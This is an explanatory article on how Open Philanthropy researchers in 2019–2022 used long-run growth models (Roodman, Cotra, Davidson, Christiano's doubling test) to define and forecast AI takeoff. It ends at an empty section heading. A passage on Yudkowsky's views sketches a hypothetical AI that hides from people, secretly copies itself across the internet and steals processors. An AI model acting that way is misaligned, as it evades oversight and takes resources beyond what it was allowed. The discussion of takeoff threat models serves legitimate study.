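# Economic growth models and AI takeoff at Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2022

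## The funder, the three works and the growth economics they use

Between 2019 and 2022 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker, used the economics of long-run growth to ask whether advanced AI could transform the world this century. Its researchers studied how fast the world economy has grown since farming began, which models explain that growth, and what those models predict once machines can do people's work. Their answers contributed to a debate about AI "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to a world transformed by far more capable AI. They helped change takeoff from a claim about one machine's intelligence to a claim about how fast the world economy doubles.

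Most of the argument comes from three works. A fourth, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI (AI with an effect comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution), explains why some of the growth economics was written, though it is not growth economics itself.

- 15 June 2020: David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE, with a less technical companion post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).
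- 18 September 2020: Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).
- 17 June 2021: Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary for general readers. The full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), followed on 25 June.
- 2021: Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, lists eleven of them in *This could be the most important century*.

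### The funder and its researchers

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky helped found, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccine trials, housing reform, farm animal welfare and, from 2015, AI safety.

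Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it in these years, sharing the top job from June 2021. He left in April 2024. Roodman wrote the growth model while on its staff. Ajeya Cotra was a Senior Research Analyst who worked on AI and on how to choose between causes. Davidson joined in 2019.

That year, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced "worldview investigations", a new line of research that would identify debatable beliefs behind the grants and expose them to criticism. One example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky admitted that the work had proved harder than expected. The team had dropped its other questions to concentrate on the timing of transformative AI, Davidson had joined it, and three write-ups were nearly done. Neither review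 mentions growth economics. Roodman thanks Karnofsky and Davidson for comments on earlier versions of his paper, so it was presumably under way some time before June 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists Roodman's paper separately from the AI forecasts, as something that "may help inform future funding priorities".

### Why a grantmaker wanted growth economics

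In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. The report grew out of talks with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra took sole responsibility for the conclusions and described them as work in progress, not Open Philanthropy's view.

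Those are very high probabilities for an extraordinary event, and Karnofsky prompted Davidson to look into whether economics gave strong reasons to reject them. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense requires growth of 30% a year, so if economists had good grounds to expect about 3% a year until 2100, they could rule it out for that period, whatever the trends in computing. Davidson concluded that economics gives no strong reason to reject the probabilities.

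Economics could have given reason to reject Cotra's forecast, but the lack of such a reason gives little support to a probability as high as 80%. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of 30% annual growth by 2100 was only around 25%, and Davidson called it unstable. Cotra's threshold was lower, at 20% growth, but I doubt that this explains so large a gap between their probabilities.

Roodman had a broader motive. He wanted to contrast an "inside view" of growth, based on the details of the present, with an "outside view", a forecast based on how often and how much growth has changed in the past. Someone taking the inside view would see slowing population growth, steady income growth in rich countries and poorer countries catching up, and would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less.

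### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. Researchers can therefore use population and average income to estimate GWP for periods with no economic accounts. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars, and gets $1.6 billion. The figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion. GWP doubled about fifteen and a half times over those twelve thousand years, and the most recent doubling took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

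An economy growing at a rate g per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 2,300 years at 0.03% growth, 230 at 0.3%, 23 at 3% and 2.6 at 30%. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive". The electrification of Britain and America took from 1880 to 1950, and at ten times that pace it would have taken seven years.

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and therefore a fixed doubling time. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. People often use "exponential" for both, which causes much confusion here. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues pointed out in 1960 that the two need different explanations. Two towns that each grow at 2% a year make a region that grows at 2%, even if their inhabitants never meet. For the growth rate to rise with size, the parts must affect each other, for example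 by copying each other's inventions.

### Inputs, returns to scale and ideas

Growth models treat the economy as one factory. Labour, capital (machines and buildings), human capital (skills) and technology go in, and output comes out. People consume much of the output and invest the rest to replace worn-out machines and add new ones. Technology here means knowledge, such as how to make a phone, rather than the phone itself.

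An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes, and exogenous if the modeller sets its path from outside the model, for instance by using United Nations population projections. Davidson also uses a narrower term, "accumulable", for an input that increases when output increases. Machines are accumulable, and so was population as long as more food led to more people.

Robert Solow's 1950s model, still taught to economics students, treats capital as endogenous and labour and technology as exogenous. Capital cannot sustain growth by itself, because with a fixed number of workers each new machine adds less output than the last. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends entirely on technology, which improves at a constant rate chosen by the modeller. Roodman objects that Solow in effect assumed the steady growth his model produces. The assumption also implies that a richer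 society makes discoveries no faster than a poor one, though richer societies spend more on research.

Letting technology respond to output changes the result because output then grows faster than inputs do. If every factory were copied, with its machines and workers, output should double, which economists call constant returns to scale. The copies can use the existing inventions, because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. Two workshops cannot use the same drill bit at once, but they can both use its design. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Paul Romer built a 1990 growth model on it. So if technology doubles along with labour and capital, there are twice as many factories and each produces more with what it has. Output more than doubles, which is called increasing returns to scale.

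Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment raises every input from 1 to 2. Doubling the three conventional inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36.

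The table extends the example by one generation. It also shows the same rules applied to two economies in which some inputs stay at 1, with equal weights for labour, capital and human capital.

| Inputs that grow | Output at the start and after each generation | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1, 4, 36, 1,764 | ×4, ×9, ×49 |
| All except technology | 1, 2, 4, 8 | ×2, ×2, ×2 |
| Capital and human capital only | 1, 1.59, 2.34, 3.28 | ×1.59, ×1.48, ×1.40 |

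Without better technology, the economy grows exponentially. If labour is also fixed, growth slows, a problem Solow solved by adding technical progress from outside the model. The accelerating case makes two generous assumptions. The first is that more output keeps producing more people, and the second is that a unit of investment always produces the same amount of new technology. The second can be relaxed somewhat, since Roodman finds that under plausible settings growth still accelerates when each discovery makes the next one harder. The first matters more for the modern world, because in rich countries more output stopped producing more people in the late nineteenth century.

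### How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

When an economy of this kind explodes, all its inputs explode together, and a single equation for output comes close to describing the whole system:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is GWP, t is time, s is a constant that sets the overall speed, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and if B is below zero, it falls. Growth is therefore exponential only when B is exactly zero, and Davidson found that growth theorists have had great trouble explaining why B would stay at zero in a real economy.

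Starting from output y₀, the equation has the solution

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

Setting y to 2y₀ gives the time that the first doubling takes:

T = y₀^(−B) · (1 − 2^(−B)) / (s·B)

The next doubling starts from 2y₀ instead of y₀, which multiplies T by 2^(−B), and the same happens at every later doubling. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about 0.683 times as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 20 / (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years, so output passes every finite level within that time.

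Any B above zero has this consequence. Roodman stressed this in a comment under Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where part of the discussion was about whether B equals 1. At B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A smaller positive B only makes the approach slower.

The equation also implies that the growth rate is 1 / (B × the time left before the date when output becomes infinite). This is a hyperbola, hence the name "hyperbolic growth". With B at 0.55, growth passes 3% a year about 61 years before that date and 30% about 7 years before it. Output increases about fiftyfold between those two points. A forecast of explosive growth therefore requires the equation to hold over one more fiftyfold expansion, even if output never becomes infinite.

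Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the same equation to two thousand years of population figures and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population diverged from the projection within a decade. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. The calculus treats innovation as an endless stream of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. When the toy economy is calculated one generation at a time, its output becomes very large but never infinite. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and can either explode or collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up. The economy took off, exhausted them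 and collapsed.

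## How takeoff came to be defined by growth rates

The debate about takeoff was at first about a single machine rather than the economy. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better designer, which could build a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made this idea central to the discussion of AI risk. He was still defending it in September 2021, in a running commentary on an essay by Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains that commentary and the conversation that followed.

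Yudkowsky tells a story there that illustrates the older picture. An AI company uses a system to help build smaller AIs. A later version works on its own design and gets better at rebuilding AIs, so the company gives it ten times as much computing time. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide from some people, and it secretly sets up another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. That version steals processors, runs experiments and reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky offers this as one possibility among many, and it doesn't require the world economy to have changed beforehand.

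In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to work out how to align AI with human aims.

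Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to recognise. Real systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so two observers watching the same events could date the start of the interval years apart.

### Transformative AI in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a term that described AI by its effect on the world, regardless of how closely it resembles a human mind. Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, so Karnofsky began with the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them.

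Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it met any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages.
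- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition includes a growth rate or a limit on how long the transition may take. Karnofsky conceded that neither strictly implies the other.

Karnofsky deliberately defined "transformative AI" more loosely than "superintelligence". An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world while remaining worse than people at much else. The looser definition allowed more routes to transformative AI, which made an early arrival more likely. Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more within twenty years.

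By December 2019, the term "transformative AI" was gaining ground among some scholars, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The term was easy to misread, so Open Philanthropy published a brief note explaining that it meant an extremely large change, and not necessarily what other people mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

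### Christiano's doubling test

The economic measure of takeoff came from outside Open Philanthropy. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on Christiano's personal blog, defined slow takeoff as a doubling of the economy "over some 4 year interval before it doubles over any 1 year interval". Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano applied the same rule to other intervals, so in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling.

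The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over any four years of growth that include that year.

For output to double in eight years, it must grow by an average of 9% a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, doubling in two takes 41%, and doubling in one takes 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than any growth on record, because world output has never doubled in anything close to four years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

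The table gives two invented paths. Both start with world output at 100, and both reach 1,071 after ten years.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 8% | 117 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 12% | 131 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 17% | 153 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 22% | 187 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 28% | 239 | 3% | 123 |
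| 8 | 40% | 335 | 3% | 127 |
| 9 | 60% | 535 | 15% | 146 |
| 10 | 100% | 1,071 | 635% | 1,071 |

On path A, output grows by a factor of 1.12 × 1.17 × 1.22 × 1.28, or 2.05, over years 4 to 7. This four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling, in year 10, so takeoff is slow. On path B, the fastest four years of growth before year 10 are years 6 to 9, when output grows by a factor of only 1.26. Output then doubles in a single year without an earlier four-year doubling, so takeoff is fast.

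At the end of year 9, output on path A is nearly four times output on path B. This is why Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The comparison holds only if both paths reach superintelligence at the same date, as they do in the table, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to assume that. Someone who believes in fast takeoff may also believe it will come earlier.

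The word "slow" has caused much confusion, and *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that it really means "smooth". On path A, the four-year doubling and the one-year doubling end only three years apart. Bostrom classed a takeoff lasting years as moderate rather than slow, although he was measuring a different interval.

Hyperbolic growth also passes the test in most cases. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, so the doubling after a four-year doubling can take less than a year only if B is above 2. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, it takes about 2.7 years, and the next two take about 1.9 and 1.3. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes Christiano's position similarly, with AI as one more, faster step in a hyperbolic trend. A slow takeoff could therefore continue the long-run pattern, if that pattern is real, whereas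 a fast takeoff would break with it.

### Why Christiano expected the slow path

Christiano argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. If both claims are true, the worse version comes first, and growth will have already risen sharply by the time the better one arrives. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great track record with past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

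Yudkowsky rejects the premise about impact. He argues that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology but have less than 10% of the impact. His main example is chimpanzees, which share most of the machinery of the human brain but have built no nuclear plants. Christiano had already answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to an ape brain still produced an enormous range of new abilities at once, so such changes exist and AI research may find one.

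The chimpanzee case shows that a small change in design can have a very large effect, but it is much weaker evidence about how often that happens when engineers are looking for useful intermediate versions and selling them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. It also traces some of his arguments to the economist Robin Hanson, known in this debate for a theory of successive "growth modes".

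Yudkowsky disliked the doubling test but was willing to predict its result. He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, then no four-year doubling will come before it. The test does distinguish the two men's predictions, but if Yudkowsky's came true, no one would be alive to check the growth figures.

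### From a comparison to a number

Cotra's 2020 draft sets the threshold for transformative AI at economic growth of 20 to 30% a year, ten times the current rate. *How Roodman’s GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes a definition of transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", provided that people use it wherever it is profitable.

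The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra said that world growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1% after it. Another tenfold increase would be an acceleration of about the same size.

Cotra added that if transformative AI arrives in year Y, the world economy more than doubles by year Y + 4. Growth of 20% a year, the bottom of the 20 to 30% range, multiplies output by 2.07 in four years. Christiano's four-year doubling requires almost the same rate, 19% a year, so an AI that only just met Cotra's threshold would produce the kind of doubling that Christiano expects before the truly explosive year.

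The four-year limit makes Cotra's definition much stricter than Karnofsky's. Davidson notes that growth took a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3% a year. AI that caused an equally large change over a century would meet Karnofsky's definition but not Cotra's. The same is true of a surveillance technology that transformed society without making anyone richer.

Filan (2021) suggested in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that a definition based on impact might be too vague about the machine itself. Cotra agreed that it lacked concreteness but thought the vagueness was useful because it avoids arguments about whether the machine has feelings or can love, and about whether the change comes from one program or many. Although the definition now concerned the economy rather than the machine, her forecast needed something more specific, so she estimated how much computation it would take to train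 a single model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere.

Davidson's "explosive growth" means growth above 30% a year, whatever the cause. It is easy to confuse with Cotra's transformative AI, which is defined by what an AI could do to growth if people used it freely. In the 2022 interview, Cotra mentioned that the owners of such systems might use them for military advantage instead. Transformative AI could then exist while the economy still grew at 3% a year. This difference in definitions may explain part of the gap between Cotra's and Davidson's probabilities.

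In August 2021 Open Philanthropy went back to describing AI in terms of what it can do. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky 2021) introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI, either one system or a collection of systems, that could automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". It closely resembles the scientist described in Karnofsky's 2016 definition.

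The definition of PASTA includes no growth threshold. Karnofsky presented PASTA as one kind of AI that could be transformative, and a jump in growth is one of its predicted effects, because more research leads to faster growth in the growth models. Cotra's thinking later moved in a similar direction. In the 2022 interview, she said that AI able to do software engineering might be enough to start the transformation, since it would speed up AI research itself. If ten years of AI research remained, a tenfold speed-up would finish it in one.

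| Source | Quantity or ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Fast: minutes to days |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Size of the transition AI brings about | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Christiano, 2018 | Order of the doublings of world output | Slow if a complete four-year doubling precedes the first one-year doubling |
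| Cotra, 2020 | Growth that AI would cause if used wherever profitable | Ten times the current rate, or about 20–30% a year |
| Davidson, 2021 | Actual growth of world output | Above 30% a year |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Ability to do research (PASTA) | All the human activities needed to speed up science and technology |

Bostrom and Christiano devised their measures outside Open Philanthropy before 2019, while Karnofsky wrote his 2016 definition from inside it. Only the last three rows belong to the research of 2019 to 2022. Open Philanthropy therefore did not invent the idea of measuring takeoff by economic doublings, but it attached a growth rate to its own term, transformative AI, and funded the historical and theoretical work needed to judge whether such a rate was plausible.

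### What the change made possible

Economists estimate world output every year, but nobody publishes an annual figure for machine intelligence as Bostrom defined it. Cotra's definition made it possible to read a date for transformative AI off a graph of projected world output, and *How Roodman’s GWP model translates to TAI timelines* uses a ruler to do this. On the middle path of Roodman's projections, world output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI at around 2037.

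The same piece advises against using that date as a forecast because Roodman's model ignores almost everything specific to AI. It also disputes defining takeoff by growth rates, arguing that the point after which people can no longer change the outcome is what matters for planning, and that this point could come several years before growth takes off.

Defining takeoff by output also lets researchers compare it with past growth. AI Impacts used Christiano's rule, including the versions for longer doublings, to look for historical cases in which growth had sped up faster than a slow takeoff would allow. The older account of a self-improving machine had no comparable historical record, which is partly why its supporters and critics argued so much from analogies, such as comparisons with chimpanzees.

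The new definitions also changed what people prepare for. In the older picture, one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can dominate everyone else. Christiano thought many colleagues were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain this advantage. He expected weaker AI to have changed the world radically before any system could provide it. If so, planning has to account for rival firms, governments and the spread of ordinary AI products from the start.

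Defining takeoff by growth rates also makes the measure depend on factors that have little to do with AI's capabilities, such as regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the end for roughly this reason. Davidson himself later timed takeoff by the share of jobs AI can do, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes.

### Growth rates and levels of output

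People also confuse a jump in output with a jump in its growth rate. Suppose a new technology raises world output by 40% in one year, after which growth returns to 3%. That single year meets Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, if the threshold is taken literally. If growth instead rises from 3% to 6% and stays there, the economy never comes near any threshold in the table, but its output overtakes the first economy's in the eleventh year and is about three times as large after fifty years.

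AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. This measure suits a one-off jump. At 3% annual growth, a 40% jump in output equals about eleven years of progress.

Christiano's test does not distinguish a one-time jump in output from a lasting rise in the growth rate. If output doubled in one year and then went back to growing at 3%, that would count as a fast takeoff, although the economy would have gained only about 23 years of ordinary growth. Davidson's report describes a feedback loop in which the growth rate keeps rising, because more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and so more output.

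## Roodman's statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's paper provides a statistical model for a growth curve that others had already drawn. It is dated June 2020, and he posted it on arXiv in May 2026. He assembled 36 estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and wrote an equation in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks. He then needed a way to fit the equation to early estimates thousands of years apart and recent ones about ten years apart.

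### The earlier curves

Von Foerster and colleagues, who announced the population "doomsday" of 13 November 2026, used 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. They solved the growth equation for population as a function of the date and found the curve that best fit the estimates. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The curve reached infinity in 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Their exponent corresponds to a B of about 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to population.

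A plague that kills a tenth of humanity leaves the population smaller for generations. Fitting a curve of population against time ignores this, because it treats each gap between the curve and an estimate as independent of the others. It is better to model how much the population grew from one estimate to the next, given where it started.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason why world population grew faster as it got larger over most of history. He assumed that more people produce more inventions, which everyone can use, and that technology limits how many people can survive. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its level. Kremer found support for this in the world figures. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other, and found that those with larger initial populations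 went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it does not depend on a single curve for the whole world.

Kremer compiled a world population series going back a million years and related growth in each interval to population at its start. Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, just before fertility began to fall around the world, estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off) of 0.11. Another version of the regression gave 1.03. Kremer had no output figures for such a long period, so he usually assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence, which let him use population as a proxy for output.

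### How Roodman built the output series

Roodman modeled output rather than population because he thought it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. To estimate output, he multiplied population by income per person at each date. His population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history for 10,000 BCE to 1400, from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the United Nations for later years. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their earliest figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's numbers.

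Income per person is harder to estimate. Maddison estimated it for the years 1 and 1000 and for many dates from 1500 on. Roodman set it at $400 in 10,000 BCE, Maddison's figure for subsistence, and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income moved in step with population on a logarithmic scale. In 1000 BCE, for example, the population of 50 million was about 68% of the way from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1, measured logarithmically. Roodman's method therefore puts income 68% of the way from $400 to $467, again logarithmically, which is $444. Multiplying by 50 million people gives an output of $22.2 billion.

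The rule fails at least once. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in this series world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

The table shows part of the series, in 1990 dollars. The last column gives average growth since the row above.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | Output ($ billions) | Growth per year |
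|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | 1.6 | |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | 22.2 | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | 78.4 | 0.13% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | 741 | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | 36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7% |

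Growth has sped up over the long run, but it slowed in the first millennium CE and again slightly after 2000. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population grew 42-fold while income per person rose by only 17%. Growth in the ancient part of the series is therefore almost entirely population growth, and most of what that part can add about acceleration was already in Kremer's data.

Roodman gave the old figures less weight because they are so uncertain. He borrowed a scale from HYDE, a database for climate modelling, which puts the possible error at 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000. An estimate with an error of h gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), so the oldest count about a third as much as the newest.

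In 1998 the economist Brad De Long published an output series covering a million years, the first of its kind. He estimated ancient incomes from ancient population growth, using a relationship he saw between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, when income and population growth rose together. He also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected both steps, because a relationship from the period when people were escaping subsistence may not hold for the millennia when they lived at it, and because goods also improved between 800 and 1800. He kept De Long's figures as a check on his own.

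### The problem with least squares

Kremer fitted his equation by least squares, which chooses the parameter values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The equation predicts growth over an interval from the population at the start, then adds a random error. Suppose it is exactly right for five-year intervals. A positive error in the first five years leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster over the next five. Because errors feed back into growth this way, ten-year growth does not follow a ten-year version of the same equation. Least squares nevertheless uses the same form for every interval. In Roodman's series, the first interval lasts 5,000 years and the last lasts nine.

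Evenly spaced data would not solve the problem, because shocks also arrive and feed back within each interval. Ignoring this probably makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

To compare least squares with his own method, Roodman simulated thousands of histories in which B was 0.552 and estimated B from each one by both methods. The least-squares estimates were too high by only 0.019 on average, but their standard deviation was 0.136. His own method had almost no average error and a standard deviation of 0.05. As he acknowledges, his method was bound to do better because he generated the histories from his own model. The simulations suggest that least squares is much less precise here but roughly right on average.

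### The model and the substitution that makes it solvable

A stochastic differential equation removes the need to choose an interval. It describes growth and random shocks over an infinitely short time, and the calculus adds up the steps to cover a year or a millennium. Financial economists use such equations to model share prices and to value options. Roodman's equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

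where Y is GWP and dt is a very short time. It has three parts:

- sY^(1+B) is the growth that comes from reinvesting output, the same term as in the simple growth equation, with B as the scale effect.
- δY is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate. If δ is negative, knowledge and equipment decay unless people renew them.
- σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW is the random shock. W is a random walk in continuous time, whose variance equals the time elapsed, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

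If s is zero, the model reduces to ordinary exponential growth, with a constant percentage rate plus shocks, so fitting the model to the data can show that growth did not accelerate.

To fit the equation, Roodman follows X = Y^(−B) instead of Y. When B is positive, X shrinks as output grows, and it reaches zero when output reaches infinity. Without decay or shocks, the equation for X is simply

dX/dt = −sB

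Explosive growth has become a straight line sloping down to zero. With decay and shocks put back, the equation is

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951, and it is known in finance as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, which analysts use for interest rates. An exact formula gives the probability of every value of X after any length of time. Roodman could thus calculate how probable each output figure was, given the one before it, and choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood.

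The solution also requires a rule for paths that reach X = 0. They can stay there, meaning output has exploded permanently, or they can bounce back. Roodman tried both rules, and the one that keeps paths at zero fitted the data better in every sample.

The substitution works only because the shocks have this form. Roodman chose it for tractability and warns that it may misrepresent how random history has been. As a percentage of output, the shocks grow in proportion to Y^(B/2). At his preferred values, the standard deviation of a one-year shock rises from about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE to about 10% in 2019. Yet annual growth in his series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. The model makes the modern economy far more erratic from year to year than it is, so its simulated futures probably vary too much.

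### The preferred estimates

Roodman mildly prefers the sample that starts in 10,000 BCE and, after 1950, uses one figure per decade plus a figure for 2019. This sample excludes the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. It gives an estimate for B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The data are clearly incompatible with a B of zero, which would mean exponential growth, and a formal test decisively rejects it.

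Starting from actual output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinite output by 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. It is this small because X had already fallen 99.7% of the way to zero, from about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to about 0.002 in 2019, with output measured in billions of dollars. Avoiding an explosion would require a run of bad shocks long enough to push X most of the way back up.

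The date also depends on the model's estimate of the economy's current growth rate. The preferred values imply average growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of output, roughly twice the actual rate, and the model has predicted too much growth since 1960.

The estimate of δ is a loss of about 0.003% a year. Its standard error is nearly four times as large, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Machines and skills wear out much faster, but Roodman suggests the low rate makes sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

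Roodman also uses B to estimate whether new technology becomes harder to produce as technology advances. The exponent φ measures how a society's existing technology affects the return on investing in more. If φ is zero, a unit of investment always yields the same amount of new technology, as in the toy economy that went from 1 to 4 to 36. If labour, capital and skills together have constant returns to scale, φ is approximately 2B − 1/(2B), which gives 0.20 with a standard error of 0.18. This estimate shows no clear sign that ideas have become harder to find over twelve thousand years. It is consistent with evidence of falling returns to research in the last century, because that century is a small part of the series.

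### How much the estimates move

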